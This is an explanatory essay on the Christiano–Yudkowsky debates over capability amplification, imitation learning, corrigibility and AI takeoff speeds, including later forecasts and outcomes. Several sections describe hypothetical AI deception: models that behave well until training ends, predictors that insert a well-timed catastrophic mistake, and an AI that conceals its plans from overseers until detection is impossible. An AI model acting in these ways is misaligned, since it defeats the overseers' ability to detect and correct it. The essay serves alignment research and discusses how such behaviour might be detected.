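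Christiano's answer makes it more plausible that the group could invent the algorithm, but does less to show that the group would be safe. He himself pointed out that workers who manipulate a theory formally may not notice that it contains an optimizer with its own goals. He hoped they could find out by examining the theory piece by piece, because such an optimizer would have to think about how to subvert the system, and the workers could inspect those thoughts. This works only if short-lived workers can share the task of understanding them.

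He said the group could similarly replace sudden creative insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions, but that a search that powerful might turn up a proposal that deceives whoever evaluates it. The evaluation would therefore have to be secure against attack.

Christiano wanted to settle the question by experiment. He could not test the invention of Hessian-free optimization, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He therefore asked Yudkowsky for simpler tasks on which their predictions differed. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to divide up such problems without acting as transistors, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, he said progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

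### Thinking that is not in words

Later in 2018 Yudkowsky gave another reason to doubt that people could check a group's thinking step by step. He said that much of what makes people intelligent never appears in what they say to themselves or to each other. He imagined somebody of average intelligence who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it. He argued that such a person would not reach general intelligence in any reasonable amount of time. A written record of the person's reasoning would look complete but leave out the essential ability to learn from play.

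To check every step, overseers would therefore have to check steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go". They would need to recognize, in each small piece of that learning, properties that add up to an intelligent and aligned system. Yudkowsky thought anyone who could do this would already have solved alignment and could use the same knowledge to build an aligned AI directly.

Christiano had considered a related obstacle in *Capability amplification*. Suppose a person's brain contains a rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to any string of bits, and the only way to consult it is to read the person the string, one bit per second. Workers with N seconds each can never get the answer for a string of N + 1 bits, however many of them there are. The loss does not matter if the rule is arbitrary, but if it contains knowledge of how to make accurate predictions, an AI that lacks it may lose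 to one that has it. A trained intuition for Go could be knowledge of this kind. In the 2018 discussion, Christiano said that amplification could recover such a skill only by learning it again from scratch, and that the important question was whether people who had never acquired it could still learn it together.

He agreed with Yudkowsky that somebody who could check small steps for all of these properties would have solved alignment, but he thought they might still be unable to build a competitive AI, for example because they could tell which ways of thinking were safe but not which were effective. He also thought that Yudkowsky had misread his proposal. He wanted inspection mainly to find out whether a particular action would cause a catastrophe, and he hoped that an AI able to cause one could learn, with little extra difficulty, to explain how. He admitted that even this has hard steps,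 because the overseers may have to examine a complicated model of the world that the AI has built before they can say why the action is dangerous.

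## Yudkowsky's objections about imitation and optimization

Even if a group of short-lived workers could think well and safely, someone would still have to train one fast model to do what the group does. Yudkowsky's other objections from 2018 are about this training. He starts from a feature of Christiano's scheme that he admired.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky thought the interesting idea in amplification was to have an AI imitate people instead of pursuing their approval. An exact imitation of a person would be just as aligned as that person, because it would do whatever the person would do. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably aligned. He was more or less content for somebody to give them the keys to the universe, because he expected them to give the keys back.

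Exact imitation would avoid what Yudkowsky called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate on scrambled cubes, count its moves and train on the resulting score. Here X is solving cubes, which they can test. But a program that also used the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals would get the same score if it solved cubes equally well. The developers want a program built only to solve cubes, but they can't write a score for that because they would have to test for every possible hidden extra behavior.

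Christiano argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, optimizes only for X, but may do so by producing an inner optimizer, a part of the trained system with a different goal. On that account, the inner optimizer would produce the phone signals, and an overseer might be able to catch it.

If an AI imitates a person exactly, nobody needs to list the hidden extras it must not add. If a programmer would never hide a transmitter in her code, a perfect copy of her would not either. Yudkowsky said Christiano's thinking continued to excite him because it bypassed the problem in this way.

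### The imitation dilemma

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he did not think it was plausible and was not relying on it. Yudkowsky thought the scheme had serious problems whether or not the imitation was perfect.

Imitating someone perfectly is harder than outperforming them. A program only has to play better than the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku to beat him, but it has to play just as he would if a scholar is to be unable to tell them apart. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI able to pass a strict Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with them, would probably be smarter than anyone alive, because it would need every human ability the test could bring out as well as its own.

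To learn a perfect imitation, the AI would have to consider hypotheses as complex as a whole human brain, and Yudkowsky didn't see how such a learner could be less than a superintelligence. Amplification can't supply this learner because the process can't start without it. Developers would therefore begin with a dangerous, unaligned superintelligence and try to use it to build an aligned one. They would have to isolate the unaligned one completely and let it learn only from recorded examples of human behavior, without asking questions of its own. They might also have to wait dangerously long for this learner after other projects could build harmful AI.

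They could aim lower and imitate people with an IQ of 90 who think for one day. But the imitations would still have to be generally intelligent and stay good under the strain of working in an enormous bureaucracy. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to learn this could already do powerful engineering and do a great deal without its overseers noticing. Christiano argued in 2022 that progress in language models had made this part of the objection look much weaker.

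If the imitation is inexact, what matters is how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky considered three cases:

- **The outputs are close.** Developers could treat each output as a list of numbers and require the imitation's numbers to be near the person's. He expected this to lose the guarantee very quickly against a clever adversary, who can choose whichever small change does the most harm. A long program can differ from a safe one in a single line.
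- **The imitation is Christiano, "but 5 IQ points dumber".** If developers knew that this was the only difference, they would have a good guarantee, since a slightly dumber Christiano would not put phone transmitters in Rubik's Cube solvers either.
- **The imitation passes a Turing test.** Here the guarantee disappears entirely, because the imitation could contain any harmful extra that a human judge can't detect. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can't make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its outputs, for the same reason.

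Developers would like the second case, but training scores usually measure something closer to the first or third. Nobody knows how to write a score that measures whether a system has the same character and slightly less intelligence. Christiano asked only that mistakes not come from harmful optimization, so he was in effect hoping that oversight would produce the second kind of inexactness without anyone having to measure it.

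Some researchers doubt that a powerful imitator would be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. They conclude that anyone who expects an advanced imitator to do this needs a very careful argument, and they try to rebut six existing ones.

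One of the six arguments comes from Yudkowsky's writing in 2008. To predict people well, a system has to decide what to pay attention to, so it may contain a part whose goal is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world, so this part would try to gain control. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part would need some model of what its choices affect. In the simplest model, they affect only the calculation it is part of. A more complicated model adds that the calculation runs on a computer on Earth and could influence things outside. Until the calculation ends, nothing the part has done has had a visible effect outside, so both models fit its experience and it should believe the simpler one. Knowing a lot about Earth doesn't remove the extra complexity, because the part would still have to work out how its choices connect to the planet.

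This is a reasonable answer to the 2008 argument, but it relies heavily on the preference for simple models, and a system that can imitate a computer scientist might make the connection anyway. Their opening argument shows that a good imitation would not wipe out humanity, but training can't distinguish a good imitation from a system that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises.

### Weeding out a dishonest predictor

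If developers can't trust any single learner, they might instead use the million competing models discussed in the 2017 exchange. Yudkowsky recalled Christiano describing predictors varied enough that at least one aimed only to predict people faithfully. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that had been wrong.

Yudkowsky tried to work out how many times they would have to ask. Suppose the full group of workers sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker can corrupt the group's conclusions by changing a billion of them, or one in a million. A dishonest predictor has to give its false messages some probability, or it could never produce them. Because probabilities add up to one, it must then give what the person really does about one millionth less probability than an honest predictor would.

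Each check against a real person therefore multiplies the dishonest predictor's odds by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After n checks its odds have shrunk to

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

of their starting value. A million checks cut them by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Seven million cut them by about 1,100, which might seem enough. But in a crowd of a million predictors, some can gain a lead by gambling. If they all bet on ten coin flips, about a thousand of them will get every flip right and come out roughly a thousand times ahead of an honest predictor that didn't bet. To beat those as well, the developers need 14 million checks, which cut the odds by about 1.2 million.

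Each check takes a day of human thought, so 14 million checks would take about 38,000 years. Yudkowsky suspected that the developers would need that many checks for every bad predictor they wanted to remove, which could happen if the bad predictors took turns cheating. He also saw no way to compare the predictors without listing each one's probability for every message a person might send, which no real computer could do, but he said he might be missing a mathematical trick.

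Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He thought such problems turn out to be either impossible or far easier than the rest of alignment. But he had lost faith in large ensembles for other reasons, including that a million predictors would not be enough. He said he had offered the ensemble only as one possible approach, and that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal.

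A discussion three years later helps explain why a million might be too few. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen presented an imitator that asks the person for help whenever plausible models of that person disagree. If the true model is among those it considers, the imitator asks less and less often, and it can't make an event much more likely than the person would have.

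Christiano replied with a hard case in which an imitator has N equally plausible models of a person, only one of which is right, and faces N decisions. At almost every decision, one wrong model's prediction differs from the rest, and it is a different model each time. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. The imitator has to ask the person every time, and most answers eliminate only one model, so it needs about N questions.

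The researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested a way to do better. Let δ be the smallest probability the true model could have before any data comes in, and let ε be the most that all the deceptive models could have together. In the simplest version, the person always answers 0 or 1 and never at random. The imitator acts alone when one answer leads the other by more than ε, because the deceptive models can't have produced such a lead, or when every surviving model agrees. Otherwise it asks. Early on, each question removes about half of the remaining probability. Once only about ε is left, a question might remove a single model with a probability of δ. The total is roughly

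log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for the simple case. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more, and he believed Yudkowsky thought so too. If there are that many bad predictors, needing only a few samples for each doesn't help much.

Christiano expects so many because, as he argued in 2016, some models that fit the data would contain intelligent beings. These beings would deliberately reproduce human behavior so that the predictor will trust them, then insert a well-timed mistake that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter find this implausible. They argue that the beings would have to pick out our world from all the important and exploitable ones, so a model that picks it out directly should be simpler. Otherwise, they say, we should also believe that some demon has fed each of us a lifetime of false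 experience. Christiano and Cohen had argued about this at length without agreeing, and neither had a way to measure ε/δ for a real system.

### Squiggles and neutral optimizers

In a long comment later in 2018, Yudkowsky moved from imitation to training in general. He predicted that trained models would have squiggles and added that a squiggle could grow into an inner optimizer.

Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of assuming that the optimizer doing the training is neutral, meaning it has no aims of its own. Gradient descent is neutral in this sense, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody can assume the same of an optimizer strong enough to reproduce human thought within limits it has to infer from human-labeled examples.

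Yudkowsky imagined Christiano replying that a weaker neutral AI would have trained each AI in the chain, going back to one that gradient descent had trained. He answered that a neutral trainer can still produce a squiggly model. If that model trains the next one, it will interpret the examples in its own squiggly way, so the second trainer isn't neutral even though the first was.

Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky meant that gradient descent is neutral only because it is weak, or that it stays neutral at any strength but the sophisticated policies it finds are not neutral. Christiano expected gradient descent to do the optimizing in nearly every case he was discussing, so the first claim would be a weak objection to his view. The second would still apply, since it amounts to saying that training creates inner optimizers.

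Christiano's main answer about squiggles was again to retrain the system on exactly the strange inputs it generates. He also guessed that a classifier fooled by slightly altered images could probably be fixed by training on such images, given enough capacity and data, though a network that handles all of them correctly probably has to be larger than one that handles most of them. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

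Yudkowsky had already said that he did not expect anyone to have a competitive method without squiggles by the time people were trying to build general AI. He would have given Ian Goodfellow, who worked on the problem, a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use the money. The squiggles were still there five years later, when *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) noted that adversaries could exploit even superhuman game-playing programs.

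### Deference and the number 51

Yudkowsky thought corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human values as a whole. He did not think training on examples labeled by people would find that core, because he considered deference an unnatural way for a mind to work.

He compared it with believing that 51, which is 3 times 17, is a prime number. He thought there could be a superintelligence that believed this, acted on it even when doing so harmed its interests, never learned otherwise and was brilliant at everything else. It might even have a fairly short description. But a mind that can divide will keep finding the factors of 51, so it would have to block every line of thought that leads to them, as well as its own attempts to repair the damage. Developers would be very unlikely to get such a mind by labeling examples with what they thought would follow if 51 were prime.

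Yudkowsky argued that deference is similar, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from it. For example, an AI with a goal of its own can usually work out that it will achieve less if people switch it off. He asked readers to imagine serving bizarre aliens who eat babies. He could just about picture a person of average intelligence growing up to obey them. He found it much harder to picture the same person still obeying after becoming vastly more intelligent, gaining the ability to rewrite their own mind and understanding exactly how the aliens worked.

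A later reader objected that the comparison mixes up two kinds of disposition. Better reasoning will eventually destroy a value that rests on a factual mistake, but no fact refutes a wish to let other people run their own lives, and some people seem to keep that wish however clever they are. The reader also saw no reason why thorough training in childhood couldn't produce lasting loyalty to the aliens. This is a good objection to the example of 51, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's claim that deference gets in the way of whatever else an agent is trying to do, which could be true even if deference involves no factual mistake.

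Christiano had already said that his scheme did not rely on deference carrying over to new situations. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he also questioned the comparison with evolution behind much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He argued that evolution did nothing to keep humans aimed at spreading their genes, whereas a developer would deliberately create situations in which the intended goal and competing goals led to different behavior, and would inspect the model's internals for warning signs.

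He added that training an AI to be corrigible is more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about one precise goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed a race of docile superhumans by simple methods. He also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares tended to assume the trained system would be far smarter than its overseer. Even if amplification failed, he said, developers could have an overseer only slightly less smart than the system in training.

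Another commenter in the same thread applied this to the aliens, asking whether they could train humans who sincerely tried to be competent and harmless assistants well enough to be of real help without a catastrophe. Christiano thought they could. The commenter at first doubted that people could learn enough about alien life to avoid every disaster, but came to think it was feasible, reasoning that there are few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognize.

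### Catching a hidden one percent

Christiano hoped that corrigibility has a "broad basin", so that a nearly corrigible system will tend to stay that way or improve. One reader suspected that the broad basin belongs instead to systems that seem corrigible until they can betray their overseers. The reader described a model that uses 99 percent of its thinking to behave well and a well-hidden 1 percent to work out whether it is still in training. Christiano did not think such a model was in the basin. He treated the example as a question about detection and explained how his three approaches to reliability might find the hidden part.

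The first is adversarial training, in which a second system, the searcher, looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers then train the model on them. The searcher has to be much more likely to find a bad input during training than the model is to meet one in use. Christiano wanted to give the searcher advantages. It could set values inside the network directly instead of finding an input that produces them. It could share the model's weights, so that the same 1 percent that looks for a chance to betray would help the searcher find one. It could also be given an easier target, such as any input that makes the model think something faintly suspicious. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a 2022 experiment, tried a modest version in which people used a software tool to find gaps in a filter meant to keep injuries out of generated text.

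Developers might also prove that the model behaves acceptably over whole ranges of inputs, instead of testing inputs one at a time. But someone would have to specify what counts as acceptable.

Another option is to read the model's thoughts. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Judging by behavior alone, the aliens would conclude that these humans always solve the problems faithfully, but if they could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would escape at the first opportunity. He warned that training against every failure that such inspection reveals could leave only the failures that nobody can understand. He said that if he were at all unsure of his methods, he would treat finding one such failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

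All three become easier if the overseer is smarter than the model, and Christiano thought earlier researchers had been so pessimistic partly because they imagined a model smarter than its overseer. Informed oversight would also deal with the Rubik's Cube program here, because an overseer that understands how the model came to write the code could ask what the odd use of memory is for. Testing the finished program would only show that it solves cubes.

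Rohin Shah, summarizing the exchange at the time, was most worried about the objections to decomposition and to inexact imitation. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if people had strong tools for reading a model's internal workings. He was much less optimistic if developers also needed mathematical verification, which he did not expect to scale far enough.

### What would have interested Yudkowsky

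Yudkowsky thought nobody could use capability amplification to build a powerful aligned AI without already having an aligned superintelligence, which he saw as a bigger problem than a need for further insights. He expected that anyone who tried would never get started, would fail because their AIs were too weak to imitate people, or would die because their AIs were strong enough to do so.

He nevertheless listed what would change his mind. Let D be the amount of error that a scheme allows. A D-imitation is then an imitation of a person with that much error, and a DD-imitation is an equally inexact imitation of a whole group of D-imitations. He would start to take a practical interest in amplification if he believed all of the following:

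1. Developers can build AIs able to learn both kinds of imitation before other, unaligned AIs end the world.
2. Both kinds reliably preserve the goodness of the people they imitate, in spite of the errors.
3. A group of D-imitations is capable enough for a "pivotal act", a feat large enough to end the danger from other people's AI, and its members' alignment really does control what the group does. DD-imitations preserve this too.
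4. Developers can either trust one very capable AI to imitate faithfully, or get faithful imitation out of many capable AIs that they mostly can't trust.

He doubted that the first option in the fourth condition would help, because anyone who could make one such AI trustworthy could use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. The second option could not involve impossibly large tables of probabilities or a trusted AI judge of unexplained origin. It would have to work with samples from about 100 carefully vetted people, which he thought was a lot to ask. Otherwise, someone would have to show him both a way to organize millions of mostly untrusted people and a government fit to run the project. He would accept the AI being slowed down by a factor of about 20, but not by a factor of a million.

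Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed almost entirely about technical matters. He would not have rejected the scheme for needing a million people, because he had a different idea of what those people would have to do. He was stricter than Yudkowsky about speed, and considered a scheme almost totally doomed if it caused even a tenfold slowdown.

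## The 2021 conversations on whether AI progress will be smooth

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky posted objections to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* in a Discord chat as he read it. Christiano joined that evening, and they argued on and off until November. Carl Shulman took part, as did Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. This time they argued about how AI would advance, with or without amplification.

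### Why investment should smooth things out

Christiano's case rests on two generalizations. When many people work steadily on a problem, most of the progress comes in small steps, because they have already taken the easy gains. And when solving a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. Powerful AI would be worth an enormous amount, so he expects the field to be crowded long before anybody builds it. He presented both generalizations as claims about what typically happens, and so as his best guess about what will happen with AI.

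Christiano also described how AI would take over the work of improving AI. At first it contributes little compared with human researchers. Later, people and AI together make progress twice as fast as before. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Growth still keeps accelerating, but AI overtakes the researchers when it can improve AI about as fast as they can. He saw no reason this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. If some system could "foom" (improve itself explosively) in a day, he expected that a system years earlier could have done so in a month.

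Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample to smooth progress was AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. Christiano replied that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had been doing the work. Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, per year from 1980 to 2015. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero was about five years ahead of this trend, then checked the ratings again and raised his estimate to about ten, conceding that this was "just a lot bigger". He still thought it would be hard to get so far ahead of an industry that had already spent trillions on research. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

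Yudkowsky doubted that investors would find the right path in time. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could know but few yet do. He argued that, on Christiano's view, nobody can spend $1 billion on the key route to powerful AI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Militaries spent vast sums before the atomic bomb, but hardly any of it on nuclear piles. AI as a whole could likewise attract a trillion dollars, with little of it going to the decisive prototype. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He was willing to bet that transformative AI would come from a far more crowded field than language modeling was in 2021.

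### Precursors that almost work

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI will come before any very powerful one. He wrote that some step in the process is always "continuous on some level", but denied that this makes the outcome smooth. In his view, *Takeoff speeds* repeatedly implied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact, and he could think of few cases where that was true.

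One of his examples was the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before it worked, it was almost critical and produced hardly any power. What matters is the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After n generations, one neutron has become kⁿ neutrons. Over 10,000 generations,

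0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005, while 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000.

Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could behave like a nuclear chain reaction, where a 0.2 percent change in k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, can separate a reaction that dies out from one that explodes. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that it might come only a month before, or an hour.

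His other example was the Wright Flyer. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were gliders, not powered airplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Cotra answered on Christiano's behalf that the first flight changed very little about travel. She said that airplanes mattered only after decades of investment, and that the quantity to watch is one that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of traveling a mile. On this view, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, perhaps with the image classifier AlexNet in 2012. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that the weakness of a first prototype depends on the physics of the technology, so we can learn little about the first general AI from the history of airplanes.

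These examples prove that a small technical difference can have an enormous effect, but they can't settle Christiano's point, which was about how often this happens. He regarded nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. Shulman added that large leaps are rare across the technologies people have studied, including computer science, and that it would be a "separate, additional miracle" for one to arrive just as AI began to speed up its own development.

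Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's behavior can change suddenly when its incentives do, even if its skill at concealment has improved steadily. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean will not act against its operators, because they would catch it. Once it is certain it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason to wait.

Yudkowsky also expected no warning from the economy. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth accelerating from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent. Yudkowsky said this was not his view, and that he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until everybody died within seconds, because regulation and slow institutions limit the economy far more than a lack of cleverness does. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but then had to wait for permission to sell it. Better AI would not make it legal to build more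 houses. He thought only an AI able to ignore the institutions would push output off its trend.

Christiano answered that people can also use AI to make robots, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that probably not every country would refuse. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would seem to fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own.

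### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky gave most weight to human evolution, the only known case in which general intelligence appeared. He said chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the planet. Christiano's reply in *Takeoff speeds* was that evolution did not select for useful minds. He argued that selection steadily improves the traits it selects for, while other traits can change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if general reasoning is useful, they will build a weak form of it as early as they can and then improve it.

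Yudkowsky thought this explained the evidence away. He argued that if a few genetic changes to an ape produced a mind that could build spacecraft, without being selected to do so, then designs that generalize this widely exist and AI researchers might find one. He later restated Christiano's argument as an analogy in which evolution built a jet engine by accident, whereas an industry that wanted speed would have sold propeller planes first. He accepted a weak version of this and called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a paper airplane that evolution could not have reached. But he saw no reason why the propeller planes should have time to double the world economy before somebody built a jet.

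Christiano's reply weakens the inference from human history to a sudden jump in AI ability. But by itself it gives no reason to expect smooth progress, so his case still depends on the argument about investment.

They also disagreed about how human brains differ from chimpanzee brains. Christiano thought the difference was mostly the number of neurons. He extrapolated the relation between brain size and ability among people down to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. This predicted an ability about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40, which seemed to him roughly right. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small ones.

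Yudkowsky argued that brain size could not be the main cause of human intelligence, because elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than apes could. He concluded that early humans must have had better mental algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having. Christiano replied that elephants seem to have fewer synapses, and that birds are clever with very small brains. He added that brain size had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds generally, so whatever made larger brains worthwhile had probably appeared long before humans did.

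Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument supported an improvement between dinosaurs and primates, while a leap from chimpanzees to humans needs one much later. Yudkowsky agreed that his argument did not require a late improvement in the same way, though he still expected many changes to the brain's circuits in the later period. This concession matters because, if most of the brain's design was already in place, the last stretch of human evolution looks more like scaling it up, and Yudkowsky had said it would affect his views on takeoff if brain size explained the transition.

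Yudkowsky also proposed a test: if systems like GPT stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, that would suggest that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind. He expected that general AI would take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four. Christiano expected more layers and perhaps a different training objective to be enough. Developers have since kept the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and added heavy reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length. That is closer to what Christiano described, although the training method could count as one of the big insights Yudkowsky expected.

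### Tallinn on where a jump could come from

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, commented on the conversations that September. He understood Yudkowsky to believe in a "pit of generality", which any AI falls into once it gets close enough to the edge. An AI could fall in when it began to improve itself, but Tallinn thought that "simply cranking up the parameters" of an ordinary machine learning experiment would also be enough. If so, a laboratory could cause a jump by spending ten times as much on its next training run, even if ability depends smoothly on spending.

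Yudkowsky was nearly sure that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could climb to superintelligence. He was less sure that an earlier stage would come in which ability rose quickly with scale alone. He and Tallinn called this earlier stage the slide, followed by the edge and the fall. Yudkowsky thought the slide could take months or even a couple of years, but he did not expect the fall to take years.

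Tallinn saw some evidence that the slope is not very steep, since humans stayed near the edge for about 100,000 years and AI took decades to pass through the human range at board games. Yudkowsky said the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff was that AlphaGo lost one game to the champion Lee Sedol.

### What Christiano would count as a violation

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's view seemed to fit anything that had already happened, so Christiano named some events it should rule out. For example, he would be surprised if, in a crowded field, one clever idea helped more than using four times as much computation. This prediction bears on amplification more directly than economic growth does because, if he is right, it limits how far a single discovery could put a new model ahead of an overseer built from the old one.

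His rule did badly on the first case they tried. By his reading of the original transformer paper, the transformer matched earlier translation systems with about a hundredth of the computation for English to German and about a tenth for English to French. He had not expected gains that large and counted them as evidence against his view. He predicted that such gains would shrink as fields grew, to less than tenfold in machine translation and less than twofold for work close to transformative AI. He said he would be badly wrong if teams of 10 or 20 people were still finding hundredfold gains by then.

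In November, Yudkowsky gave Christiano a new possible example of a sudden jump. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, estimated that the previous system would have needed about four times as many. Yudkowsky thought this might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano answered that only a few academics had worked on this benchmark, and that it had probably seen fourfold and twofold gains in the previous two years. Under his view, he said, such events had a probability of perhaps 10 percent, and nobody could refute it by collecting the ones that happened while ignoring the unremarkable results.

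Yudkowsky concluded instead that if a neglected area of AI could still produce a fourfold gain in 2021, the last step to general AI might also come from a neglected area.

### How little they said about oversight

The exchanges on takeoff do not really discuss amplification or distillation. Neither man asked whether an overseer built from one model could supervise the next. Christiano came closest when he said the basic reason to fear misaligned AI was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". He thought a fast takeoff mattered mostly because it made advance preparation more useful.

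Yudkowsky objected that *Takeoff speeds* assumes whoever builds the most powerful AI can also align it. Several times he accepted smooth progress for the sake of argument and said that everybody would still die. In his comments to Tallinn, he described a failure that resembles a break in Christiano's induction. Developers train an AI to be corrigible on tasks where they can easily see whether it is plotting, then check it on harder tasks where they can still tell. They keep adjusting the training until it passes. It then kills them on the first task where they can no longer tell.

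That story doesn't require a large step between one task and the next. The 2021 conversations therefore can't settle the 2018 dispute, and neither man treated them as settling it.

### The forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on bets. Christiano offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied that he also expected most trends to continue for the next few years, but thought more of them would break than Christiano did.

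The clearest disagreement they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students in which a gold medal usually requires solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky thought AI had a lot of untapped potential in mathematics, and gave at least a 16 percent chance that it would be able to win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano began with about 1 percent for 2024 and less than 4 percent for 2025, then raised his forecast to 8 percent after seeing from past contests that four solutions are sometimes enough. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was also about 8 percent, with a median date of 2039.

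| Forecast from 2021 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 8% | at least 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem at an Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | 4% | no figure | Did not happen, under Christiano's rule for choosing the problem |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before world output grows 7% a year for a sustained period | about 33% | no figure for this exact event | Happened in November 2026, with some human guidance |

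In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Neither solved the last problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems fell one point short of gold and took up to three days to produce some of their answers.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano said in advance that an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. It would also raise Christiano's estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from about 30 percent to 50 percent. Yudkowsky had listed early success at the Olympiad as a sign that his view of the world was right, though he called their collection of forecasts "pretty bare".

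Both men had therefore agreed in advance that gold would count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The result suggests that AI mathematics improved faster than Christiano expected. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because AI had narrowly missed gold a year earlier.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, came up because Yudkowsky wanted an example of an achievement that could be brilliant without making anybody much money. He gave a 40 percent chance that AI would prove it before the world ended if the world ended within about five years, and 65 percent if the end came later. Christiano gave a one in three chance of a proof before sustained economic growth of 7 percent a year. He soon added that such a proof would not surprise him much, because growth that fast would come near the end of the process.

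*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided much of the approach, so a strict judge might not call the proof automated. World output was growing far more slowly than 7 percent at the time. This result also favors Yudkowsky somewhat, but it is only weak evidence against Christiano's view because he had given the event a one-in-three chance.

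Christiano also predicted that competitors would erode the markup on Nvidia's AI chips, and that Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. His general argument relies on money attracting rivals who close large leads, but Nvidia's rivals were much slower than he expected.

### What has happened since

The longest record of how smoothly AI abilities have improved comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, most of them in software, then found the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when it reached about an hour. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by late 2026. The strongest models now often finish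 software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least kept to the trend.

This is good evidence for Christiano's view. If new models arrive every few months, each can usually handle tasks less than twice as long as the previous one could. But the measure covers only tasks with clear success criteria, and a model that can do twice as much work may be more than twice as hard to oversee.

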